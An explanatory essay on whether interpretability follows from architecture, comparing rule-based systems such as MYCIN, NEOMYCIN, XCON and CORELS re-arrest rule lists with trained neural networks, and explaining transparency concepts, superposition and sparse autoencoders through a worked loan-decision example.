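# Does interpretability follow from architecture? Symbolic reasoning compared with trained neural networks

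## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a computer system gets from its input to its output. The two main families of artificial intelligence are symbolic systems and neural networks. A symbolic system reasons by applying explicit rules to discrete symbols such as "fever" or "x = 3". A neural network computes its answer with numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Symbolic systems led at first, but neural networks overtook them in the early 2010s and now underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. A third approach, neurosymbolic AI, combines the two, often by using a network to turn raw data into symbols and a rule-based part to reason over them.

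People who favour symbolic or neurosymbolic systems often give transparency as a reason. They hold that a rule-based system is open to inspection because of its architecture, meaning the parts, connections and constraints that a designer fixes before the system learns anything. A neural network, on their view, is closed to inspection because its knowledge ends up in millions or billions of learned numbers. A very small example shows what is right about this view and where it becomes doubtful.

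### One loan decision, made twice

Suppose a lender wants a program that decides whether to grant a loan from three facts: the applicant's yearly income, the share of it that goes on debt (the debt ratio), and the number of late payments in the past two years. The lender could write three rules:

1. If the applicant has three or more late payments, refuse.
2. If the debt ratio is above 0.40 and income is below $50,000, refuse.
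3. Otherwise, grant.

Or the lender could train a tiny network on past loans. The designer fixes the architecture (three inputs, two intermediate units, one output) and training supplies eleven numbers. The ones here are invented, with income counted in units of $100,000:

- h₁ = max(0, 1.3 × income − 2.1 × debt + 0.4 × late + 0.6)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.7 × income + 1.8 × debt + 0.9 × late − 0.5)
- score = 1.1 × h₁ − 1.6 × h₂ + 0.3, and the loan goes through if the score is above zero.

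Suppose an applicant has an income of $42,000, a debt ratio of 0.45 and one late payment. Under the written rules, rule 2 applies and the answer is no. The trace, which is the record of the steps a system took to reach one output, is one line long, and the applicant can act on it by earning $50,000 or lowering the debt ratio to 0.40. In the network, h₁ is 0.601, h₂ is 0.916 and the score is −0.50, so the answer is again no. All of the arithmetic is visible, but there is no reason in words, because h₁ and h₂ have no names and nobody chose what they should stand for.

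As long as both units are above zero, the three lines simplify to one: score = 2.55 × income − 5.19 × debt − 1.0 × late + 1.76. A late payment then lowers the score by one point, and this applicant would need an income of about $62,000. The formula doesn't apply to someone with an income of $90,000 and a debt ratio of 0.10, because h₂ stays at zero. For that person, a first late payment *raises* the score from 2.02 to 2.46. No lender would write that rule, but anyone could find it by hand because there are only eleven numbers to check.

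The rules also don't explain why the threshold is 0.40, specify whether a payment one day overdue counts as late, or show whether the clerk typed in the right figure. And three rules are as unrepresentative of real symbolic systems as eleven weights are of real networks.

### Three claims in one

The idea that interpretability follows from architecture combines three claims: that explicit symbolic structure is enough for transparency, that learned weights stay opaque whatever tools we use to study them, and that design matters more than size or tools. Hardly anyone explicitly argues for all three.

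The most common version of the claim, and the one least often argued for, is that using symbols is enough to make a system interpretable. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a feature of November 2025, reports the view of Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, that symbolic AI is transparent to humans and so avoids the "black box" syndrome. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, an announcement of November 2026, applies the same idea to a planned system that will "reason through a problem and show its work". A neural network will spot defects in images of welds, and a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts supplied by experts, will connect each defect to its likely causes. Porosity in a weld, for instance, can come from moving the electrode too fast. By following these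 links, the system can give the reason for its advice. The team is still building and testing it, at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and with General Motors, so for now the promised explanations are based on the design. They also cover only part of the system, because the graph can show why porosity suggests that the electrode moved too fast, but not why the network identified a patch of pixels as porosity.

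The clearest statement that weights are opaque comes from *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), which lists six limitations of purely neural models and calls them "perhaps fundamentally irreparable". One of the six is that networks "function as black-box systems". *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes very large networks "that are not humanly possible to inspect" and calls extracting knowledge from large language models daunting, if not impossible. Neither text quite says that no tool could ever help, and d'Avila Garcez can't say it, because his own programme depends on such tools. He wants researchers to extract symbolic rules from parts of a network during training, reason about those rules, put the results back into the network and train again. His position is closer to the view that opacity grows with size and that a good method can reduce it.

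Researchers in mechanistic interpretability make the opposite bet. They try to work out the algorithm a trained network runs by studying its weights and activations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state this bet as a principle they call Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise to new data. They present it as a conjecture and argue that the research would be intractable without it.

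Belle and Marcus attack the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need", and d'Avila Garcez would prefer smaller networks whose architecture or training objective designers control. Most of their argument concerns reliable reasoning, with transparency as a hoped-for extra. Belle and Marcus write that symbols would "possibly aid in transparency", and they warn that neurosymbolic AI is no magic solution for trustworthiness. Their opponents also argue about capability. Richard Sutton, the computer scientist whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* credits progress in AI to data and computing power, told the Scientific American journalist that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Whether he is right doesn't settle which kind of system a person can understand.

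### The version with conditions attached

Neurosymbolic researchers make a more careful claim. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions at an October 2026 workshop of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. It says neurosymbolic models can "typically be regarded as interpretable by design" if their symbolic reasoning is of bounded complexity and their neural and symbolic parts agree on what the symbols mean. A model is interpretable by design if a person can read its reasoning without a separate explanation method.

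The authors' own remark that some logic solvers handle problems with millions of variables, which no human could do, shows why complexity must be bounded. Each step of such a solver is as explicit as rule 2 above, but there are far too many steps to follow. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026), a review of 273 studies, similarly concludes that "symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability". According to the review, interpretability also depends on length, on the choice among logical forms that express the same content, and on presentation, such as how the author groups and names the parts.

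Agreement on meaning is a subtler requirement. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 as probabilities. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A designer can force the network's output to lie between 0 and 1, so that it looks like a probability, but this doesn't make it 0.14. The same can happen with words. Say a network reads scanned bank statements and passes "late payments: 3" to the lender's rules. Rule 1 applies, and the trace records this accurately. But the trace can't show whether the network counted late payments or reacted to the letterhead of a bank whose customers often pay late. The link between a symbol and what it is meant to stand for is called its grounding. When a hybrid system gets right answers from symbols with unintended meanings, researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

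Marra and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation drawn from the symbolic part is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain "how the neural component produced its symbols". To explain that, they point to methods that trace computations inside the network. Someone who strictly believes that weights are opaque would dismiss these methods.

The cases below test the two conditions on systems ranging from a medical expert system to a production language model. Some systems have rules and no neural part, so only the amount of reasoning and the meanings their designers gave the symbols are in question. Others have no designed symbols, so the test is whether a person can recover something as legible as a bounded set of rules, and whether the names people give to what they find are correct.

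### What "interpretable" can mean

People who disagree about whether a system is interpretable often mean different things by the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's answers but may not reveal the mechanism. He then divided transparency into three kinds.

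*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A model passes this test if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Both loan programs pass. Lipton noticed that the test has two versions, one about the size of the model and one about the work needed for a single answer. A decision tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on the way to each answer can have over a million endpoints, so any one decision is easy to follow, but the whole tree is too large for a person to step through. He concluded that rule-based systems, decision trees and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

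*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. The loan rules meet this requirement, but the network doesn't because h₁ has no obvious meaning. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which attaches a weight to each input. Lipton warns against trusting such weights too readily. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

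Lipton applies *algorithmic transparency* to the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but there is no such proof for deep learning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three terms but uses *algorithmic transparency* for models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, that would include any neural network with published weights, although deep networks are the standard example of models that lack algorithmic transparency under Lipton's definition.

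In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency differently, into three kinds. Creel sets aside corporate and government secrecy and looks at systems that are opaque even to skilled people with full access. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved. Creel holds that none of these guarantees the others. Lipton's term covers only the learning algorithm, but Creel notes that functional transparency in machine learning has to cover both the learning algorithm and the algorithm that results from it.

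One of her examples counts against assuming that a program is transparent because people wrote it. Climate models combine many smaller models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and programmers get them to work together with local fixes that aren't motivated by theory. As these fixes accumulate, nobody may be sure which algorithm the full model carries out.

With these distinctions, the two camps seem to disagree less. People who praise a symbolic system for its trace are praising something close to run transparency, for one decision at a time, while those who call a neural network opaque usually mean that it lacks functional transparency. The record of a network's run can be complete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly and can intervene at any point to any precision, yet still struggle to understand the network.

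### Understanding a system and checking its answers

A person can also check an answer without understanding where it came from. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, uses a neural network to propose proof steps and writes the proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer verify each step. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that Lean guarantees the proof is correct, but AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a particular lemma, or intermediate result. They describe such systems as transparent in their outputs and opaque in their decision-making. Conversely, everyone at the bank may understand the three loan rules perfectly, and the rules may still be a bad lending policy.

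The same gap can exist between a system and an explanation of it. Suppose someone uses the three written rules to explain what the loan network does. The rules and the network agree on the applicant with an income of $42,000. If that income rises to $55,000, they disagree, because the rules grant the loan while the network's score is still −0.17. A longer list of rules might match the network on every applicant and yet contain nothing that corresponds to h₁ or h₂. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching outputs behavioural faithfulness. What they call explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match, layer by layer. An account that only reproduces the outputs can be useful for prediction, but a faithful explanation has to describe the computation that produced them.

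### The parts of a network

Weights stay fixed once training ends. The loan network has eleven, which are the same for every applicant (strictly, three of them are constants called biases). Stan and colleagues report that deep networks have millions and even trillions. An activation is a number that the network computes for one input, such as the 0.601 at h₁ for the applicant with an income of $42,000.

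A neuron is one unit of the network, and its activation is a single number. The loan network has two neurons between input and output, h₁ and h₂. Larger networks arrange their neurons in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. The "max(0, …)" in the formulas sets a neuron's activation to zero when its sum is negative, which is why the effect of a late payment changed direction from one applicant to another.

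A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally: that an applicant is overstretched, say, or that a sentence is in French. Features are generally not single neurons or weights, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who compare them to subatomic particles, things that researchers have to posit and then go looking for. (Statisticians and credit modellers use "feature" for an input column such as income, which is a different thing.)

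A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one identifiable computation. In the loan network, the path from the debt ratio through h₂ to the score is about as simple as a circuit can be. A higher debt ratio raises h₂, which lowers the score. Finding a circuit in a large network means picking out the few connections that matter for one task from the very many that don't.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. This makes a network harder to read neuron by neuron than it would be if each neuron stood for one thing. For example, one neuron in a bigger lending network might become active both for applicants who rent their homes and for forms that arrive after midnight. No single label fits that neuron, and its activation alone doesn't show which of the two is present.

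Superposition is a hypothesis about why such neurons exist, and researchers dispute how much it explains. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading unrelated features over the same neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature gets its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, one multiplies the two activations by the matching numbers in its direction and adds the results. If only one feature is present, at full strength, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so it can be identified. If all three are present at full strength, the activations cancel to zero, just as if no feature were present. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together.

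A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this kind of mixing. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that converts them into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training typically minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the numbers in the list: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|, where x is the original set of activations, x̂ the rebuilt one, each fᵢ an entry in the list, and λ the weight of the penalty. Researchers then look at the inputs that make an entry large and give it a name, which is a judgement that can be wrong. The method assumes that features combine by addition, an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave out of their definition of a feature.

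## Rule-based expert systems: MYCIN and XCON

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to work out which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and to recommend antibiotics. It was an expert system, which means that its builders interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules, and had a general program apply the rules to new cases. Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to configure the computers it sold. People wrote all the rules in both systems, and neither had learned weights, so they are good test cases for whether explicit symbols are enough for transparency.

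*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's book on the project, mentions a survey of 200 physicians in which high-quality explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN's rule 9 is typical. If an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and spherical (a coccus), then there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the team built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template. The program could therefore print any rule as a readable sentence, including rules that doctors added later.

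MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working from the question back to the data. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that drew a conclusion about identity and tried them one by one. Rule 9, for example, required the Gram stain, so finding the Gram stain became a new goal. MYCIN then tried any rules that drew a conclusion about the stain, and if there were none, it asked the doctor. The original question grew into a tree of smaller ones, which the program stored along with a record of which rules succeeded and which clause made each of the others fail.

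The 0.8 in rule 9 is a certainty factor, a number on a scale where 1 means definitely true and −1 definitely false. Two rules for meningitis show how these numbers combine. Both apply when the meningitis is bacterial and the evidence is only circumstantial, with no laboratory identification. Rule 543 gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.4 if the patient is taking corticosteroids. Rule 535 gives it 0.2 if the patient is an alcoholic over the age of 17. For two positive factors a and b, MYCIN's formula is a + b × (1 − a), so a patient who fits both rules gets

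0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52.

The second rule closes a fifth of the gap between 0.4 and certainty. The order of the rules makes no difference, since 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 is also 0.52. If a rule's conditions are uncertain, the program scales down the rule's contribution. For example, if the certainty that the meningitis is bacterial is only 0.8, the two rules contribute 0.32 and 0.16, and the total is about 0.43.

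Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it's harder to say what 0.52 means. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, examined the rules in a 1983 article. In the book version, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he says that the numbers in causal rules generally mix probability with costs and benefits. A high number can mean that an organism is a likely cause, or that it would be dangerous to leave untreated. The trace shows the number, but not how much of it reflects probability and how much reflects costs and benefits.

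### Asking WHY and HOW

Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation about an organism from a blood culture. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering.

MYCIN prints an explanation that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by rule 37. It lists the conditions already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule assigns 0.8 to the category Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, and 0.1 to *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

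The doctor types WHY again, and the program moves one level up the tree, showing that rule 3 requires the category to determine the organism's identity. The doctor then goes in the other direction by typing HOW 1.3, which refers to the line saying that the organism is facultative. The program shows that rule 27 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. Finally, the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism was Gram-negative. The reply is "You said so", with a reference to question 11.

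This is a good trace by any standard. It runs from the current question up to the diagnosis and down to the doctor's own words, and it comes from the record of the rules that the program actually tried, so nobody has to guess whether the account matches the computation. (It does depend on the programmers in one respect. Scott and colleagues wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built their own understanding of the rule interpreter into those routines.)

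The weakness is that MYCIN interprets WHY narrowly. According to Clancey, the program treats the word as a request for the rule that needs this fact and the goal that rule serves. A doctor might equally mean "Why is this rule true?" or "Why are you asking about this now?" Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer either question.

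### A rule without its reason

These other meanings of WHY became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. The team expected that students could learn from rules that experts had supplied, but Clancey was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student. He based this on reading the rule base closely and building the tutor, not on a trial comparing groups of students, but the gaps he found are easy to verify.

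Clancey's best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." A student who types WHY can get only the rule and the goal. The rule base doesn't contain the reason, which is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why the rule was so difficult to understand, since he knew what all the words meant but still couldn't see why it was correct.

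Wallis and Shortliffe made the same complaint in 1982 about a rule for prescribing two antibiotics together, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside. The rule omits the reason for combining them, which is that they reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally took but had left out earlier. An expert reaches the right answer without the justification because the justification hardly ever changes from one patient to the next.

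Knowing the reason for a rule matters when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline is meant to protect their teeth can decide to break it if a child's infection could be fatal without the drug. Clancey also mentions a fungal meningitis that unexpectedly appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally caught it only after travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but freak winds had carried the organisms to the coast. Someone who understands how people catch the disease can work that out, but a program that stores only the link between travel and infection can't.

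Adding the justifications isn't a complete solution either, because justifications have no natural end. One can ask how tetracycline binds to bone and which molecules are involved, and Clancey remarks that the explanation soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. People stop asking when they reach something familiar, such as the fact that nobody wants black teeth. How well someone understands a rule therefore depends partly on what that person already knows, which no architecture can determine in advance.

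### Strategy in the order of the clauses

Clancey's other finding concerns the way MYCIN approached a case. Rule 535, the one about alcoholism, has five conditions in this order:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. The evidence is only circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but in MYCIN it determines which questions the doctor sees, because the program checks the conditions from top to bottom and stops when one fails. With a ten-year-old patient, it stops at condition 4 and never asks about drinking. Whoever wrote the rule obviously had in mind that children are rarely alcoholics, but the rule only puts age before alcohol, without giving the reason. Similarly, the first three conditions make the program establish meningitis before it considers bacteria,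 a sensible plan that MYCIN cannot explain.

Other parts of the order have no clinical reasoning behind them, though a student would look for it. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order someone typed them in. Rule 535 comes before rule 543, so alcoholism comes up before steroids. In one consultation that Clancey prints, the program asks in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, hospital infection, throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen, and burns.

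MYCIN's trace shows deliberate order and accidental order in the same way, so someone trying to learn from it can't tell which parts of the behaviour are worth copying. In Creel's terms, MYCIN is very transparent about a single run but less transparent about the algorithm its rules jointly carry out.

### What NEOMYCIN made explicit

Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's rule base into a new system called NEOMYCIN. They took the diagnostic strategy out of the rules' clauses and wrote it as separate rules, called meta-rules. One meta-rule tells the program to pursue unusual causes if there are any. It comes after a rule for common causes, and the designers marked that order as deliberate. They also wrote down the hierarchy of diseases and labelled relations such as "cause" and "subtype", which MYCIN's rules had left unlabelled.

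When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, for example, NEOMYCIN looks up the organisms labelled "unusual causes" and considers each in turn. A low white blood cell count would be relevant to some of them, but the program first asks the broader question of whether the patient's defences are weakened, as a physician would. The program can now display the reason for the order of its questions.

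NEOMYCIN still left some of its strategy implicit in the order of its meta-rules. Clancey writes that none of the systems he compares, including NEOMYCIN, represents the causal knowledge that justifies its rules. However, he wrote a separate program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain.

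Clancey's team needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the clauses in MYCIN's rules were for. Neither his 1983 article nor his 1993 retrospective reports a trial testing whether students learned more from NEOMYCIN than from MYCIN, so the case for NEOMYCIN rests on what it could explain in principle.

By 1993 Clancey still defended the separation of strategy from medical knowledge, but he had noticed a drawback. NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule for asking general questions before specific ones. A designer could replace this rule with the conditions that make it good advice, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare. The program would then need information about how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it would fail to apply the advice in some cases where it might have helped. Clancey had also changed his mind about transparency.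 He now saw a "glass box" as a relation between a design and the practices of the people who use it, rather than an inherent property of a representation.

### XCON and the effect of one more rule

MYCIN's problems concerned what individual rules left out. XCON shows what happens when thousands of rules keep changing. It began as R1, a program by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. The program corrected orders for VAX computers when customers forgot a cable or chose incompatible parts, and it drew diagrams of how to assemble the computer. *R1* (McDermott, 1981) reports that a typical system had about 90 components and that Digital had used the program regularly since January 1980. The program needed little search because its rules were usually enough to determine each next step.

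Digital kept releasing new products, and each one required new rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and rewrote the system in it.

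The difficulty of changing a program is somewhat different from the difficulty of predicting what a change will do. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, address prediction more directly. They call XCON's maintenance a nightmare and say that in large rule-based systems the function of each rule is usually not well specified, so people find the rules hard to understand and modify. They also blame the interpreter's hidden policies for choosing among rules that apply at the same time.

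Such policies matter because adding one rule can change what another does. Suppose one rule puts each circuit board in the first free slot, and a maintainer adds another that puts boards of one type next to the fan. Both rules match when a board of that type comes up. Many rule languages then run the rule with the more specific conditions, so the new rule now handles some of the old rule's cases. The old rule's text is unchanged, so a reader can discover its new behavior only by considering the two rules together. With 6,200 rules there are more than 19 million pairs, though most never interact.

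Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that Digital's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. The company divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. This made the work manageable, but each person knew only part of XCON, and people understood the whole system only as a group.

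Wright and colleagues built a similar program for AT&T's telephone equipment, where some products changed almost as fast as Digital's. They wrote the product knowledge mainly as descriptions of parts and constraints, in a language that checks them for contradictions, and they say that product experts could follow it with a little help. This is their assessment of their own work, and they don't compare it with XCON on the same task. Still, both programs are symbolic, which suggests that some of the difficulty one might attribute to size depends on the notation and checking tools.

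### The names in the rules

The computer scientist Drew McDermott also gave a reason to doubt how much a reader understands of even a single rule, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then took the names as evidence of what the programs did. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the key passage from a later essay by Melanie Mitchell. McDermott says that a researcher who calls his program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he has to prove, and that he should call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it performs some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, quotes another of his examples, a program that records happiness as a state of mind. Once STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program seems to hold much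 less knowledge about happiness.

MYCIN's rule 9 is easy to put through the same test. With arbitrary codes in place of the medical terms, it becomes:

*If G0101 of G0100 is G0102, and G0103 of G0100 is G0104, then there is evidence (0.8) that G0105 of G0100 is G0106.*

As long as the codes are the same in every rule and in the doctor's answers, MYCIN runs exactly as before. It tries the same rules in the same order and arrives at the same certainty factors. The trace still shows which conditions led to which conclusion. The program itself therefore contains both the logical structure and the numbers. The tetracycline rule, for example, would still compare something with 8.

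Replacing the words in a rule with arbitrary symbols removes everything the reader was adding. A doctor who sees the word "tetracycline" may remember what the drug does to teeth, but nobody will remember anything about G0302. Clancey points out that the rule base never states that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Readers of rule 543 make that connection without noticing, because the words "bacterial" and "E. coli" appear a line apart. In his 1993 retrospective, he similarly corrected the label on his own printout of the rules, "What Mycin Knows", which he thought would have been more accurate as "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

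Names are still useful despite McDermott's test, because they connect MYCIN to the patient. If the screen showed codes instead, no doctor could answer the program's questions. When the program prompts for the Gram stain, a person looks through a microscope and types the result. The people at the keyboard ground MYCIN's symbols, as long as the doctor and the rule's author mean the same thing by a word.

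The meanings of MYCIN's terms sometimes drifted. Clancey found that "significant" had come to mean both that a culture showed evidence of infection and that it was free of contamination, because different authors had used the term for whatever they needed. The program's results were still correct, so nothing drew attention to the change. People caused this drift, but a network can also learn symbols with the wrong meanings, as happens with networks that learn to add handwritten digits.

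### Reading a step and correcting it

The best reply to all these criticisms is that people could inspect and correct each step. In a consultation that Clancey prints, the doctor answers no when asked whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. Rule 343 then gives the conclusion that the patient is not immunosuppressed, and from this rule 395 gives the conclusion that the patient has not received corticosteroids, both with certainty 1.0. MYCIN therefore skips the question about steroids, and rule 543 fails.

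Suppose the patient was taking steroids and the doctor had answered the earlier question wrongly. The doctor can ask whether the program considered steroids, and then how it concluded that there were none. This leads back to question 23, where the doctor can change the answer. An expert looking at the same trace might decide that rule 395's certainty factor is too high and lower it. A neural network of the 1970s or 1980s had no such line for a doctor to find and edit. Correcting it meant retraining it, which adjusts many weights at once and can change the answers to other cases.

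Clancey's critique also depends on this advantage, since he could discover what the rules left out only because he could read them. In a postscript he defends the rules on similar grounds, arguing that their uniform format let the team build and test MYCIN quickly, and that writing medical knowledge explicitly allowed people to examine and improve it. XCON's history supports his defense up to a point, because Digital's staff changed thousands of rules a year and kept the system working.

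But correcting a rule safely requires understanding it as well as finding it. Rule 500 in MYCIN is a table that divides the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into five ranges and gives each range its own certainty factors for bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular meningitis. Clancey doubted that a physician new to MYCIN could safely modify it without first learning why it was correct. When he asked an expert, he learned that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production, so low levels suggest a brief illness and high levels a severe or long one. The table doesn't include this explanation. A physician who changes one of its numbers also has to consider which other rules use the result. Later researchers tried to reduce this burden by deliberately keeping models short, as with rule lists for predicting re-arrest.

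## Short rule lists for predicting re-arrest

A program can also learn its rules from records of past cases, and its designer can require the list of rules to be short enough to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models like this whenever a prediction can seriously harm someone. She objects to the common alternative of using a black box and building a second, simpler model to explain it.

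She points out that if the second model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which. She also objects, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, that an explanation can match the outputs without describing the computation. Suppose a black-box program predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could imitate it quite well with a rule about race. A defendant would then hear that the program flagged him because he is black, although it never used race.

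Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

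Experts designed COMPAS, which isn't a neural network, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. She calls it a black box because it is secret, not because it is complicated. She also accepts some neural networks as interpretable, such as one that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images. For her, interpretability depends on whether the designer constrained the model so that people could follow it, and using symbols is only one way to do that.

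### The list and two people

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that learns such models. Rudin is one of the authors. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it produced this complete model for predicting re-arrest within two years:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict re-arrest.
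2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Suppose Tom is 19 and has no prior offences, while Anna is 24 and has three. Tom matches rule 1, so the model predicts that the police will arrest him again. Anna is a year too old for rule 2 and one offence short of rule 3, so the model predicts that the police won't arrest her again.

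Anyone can see what decided each case, and many people will object to it. The model predicts re-arrest for a young man with a clean record but not for a woman with three offences, and it would not predict re-arrest for Tom if he were a woman. Tom's lawyer could make that argument in court after reading the rules for a minute. To make a similar argument about a COMPAS score, the lawyer would first have to find out what the score depends on.

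Like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, though, rule 1 comes without a reason. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models only make predictions and don't identify causes. A reader also can't tell from the four lines that "re-arrest" means prosecutors charged someone with a new crime within two years. Someone who committed a crime undetected therefore counts as a success, and someone wrongly charged counts as a failure.

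### How accurate the list is

Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 records from 2013 and 2014 into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The CORELS lists were right about 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test parts, which was nearly two percentage points for both. Eight other learning methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, were not significantly more accurate in the statistical sense.

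So the readable model was no less accurate than the other, but neither is very accurate. About 46% of the people in the data faced a new charge, so a program that always predicted "no" would be right 54% of the time.

Both models also made similar errors by race, wrongly predicting re-arrest more often for black defendants and no re-arrest more often for white defendants. ProPublica, which published the data, had treated this pattern as evidence that COMPAS was biased. The rule list shows one way this pattern could arise without any rule about race, since the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. In one experiment, the researchers included race as an input, but CORELS never used it. They don't claim that this makes the lists fair, only that a transparent model makes fairness easier to debate.

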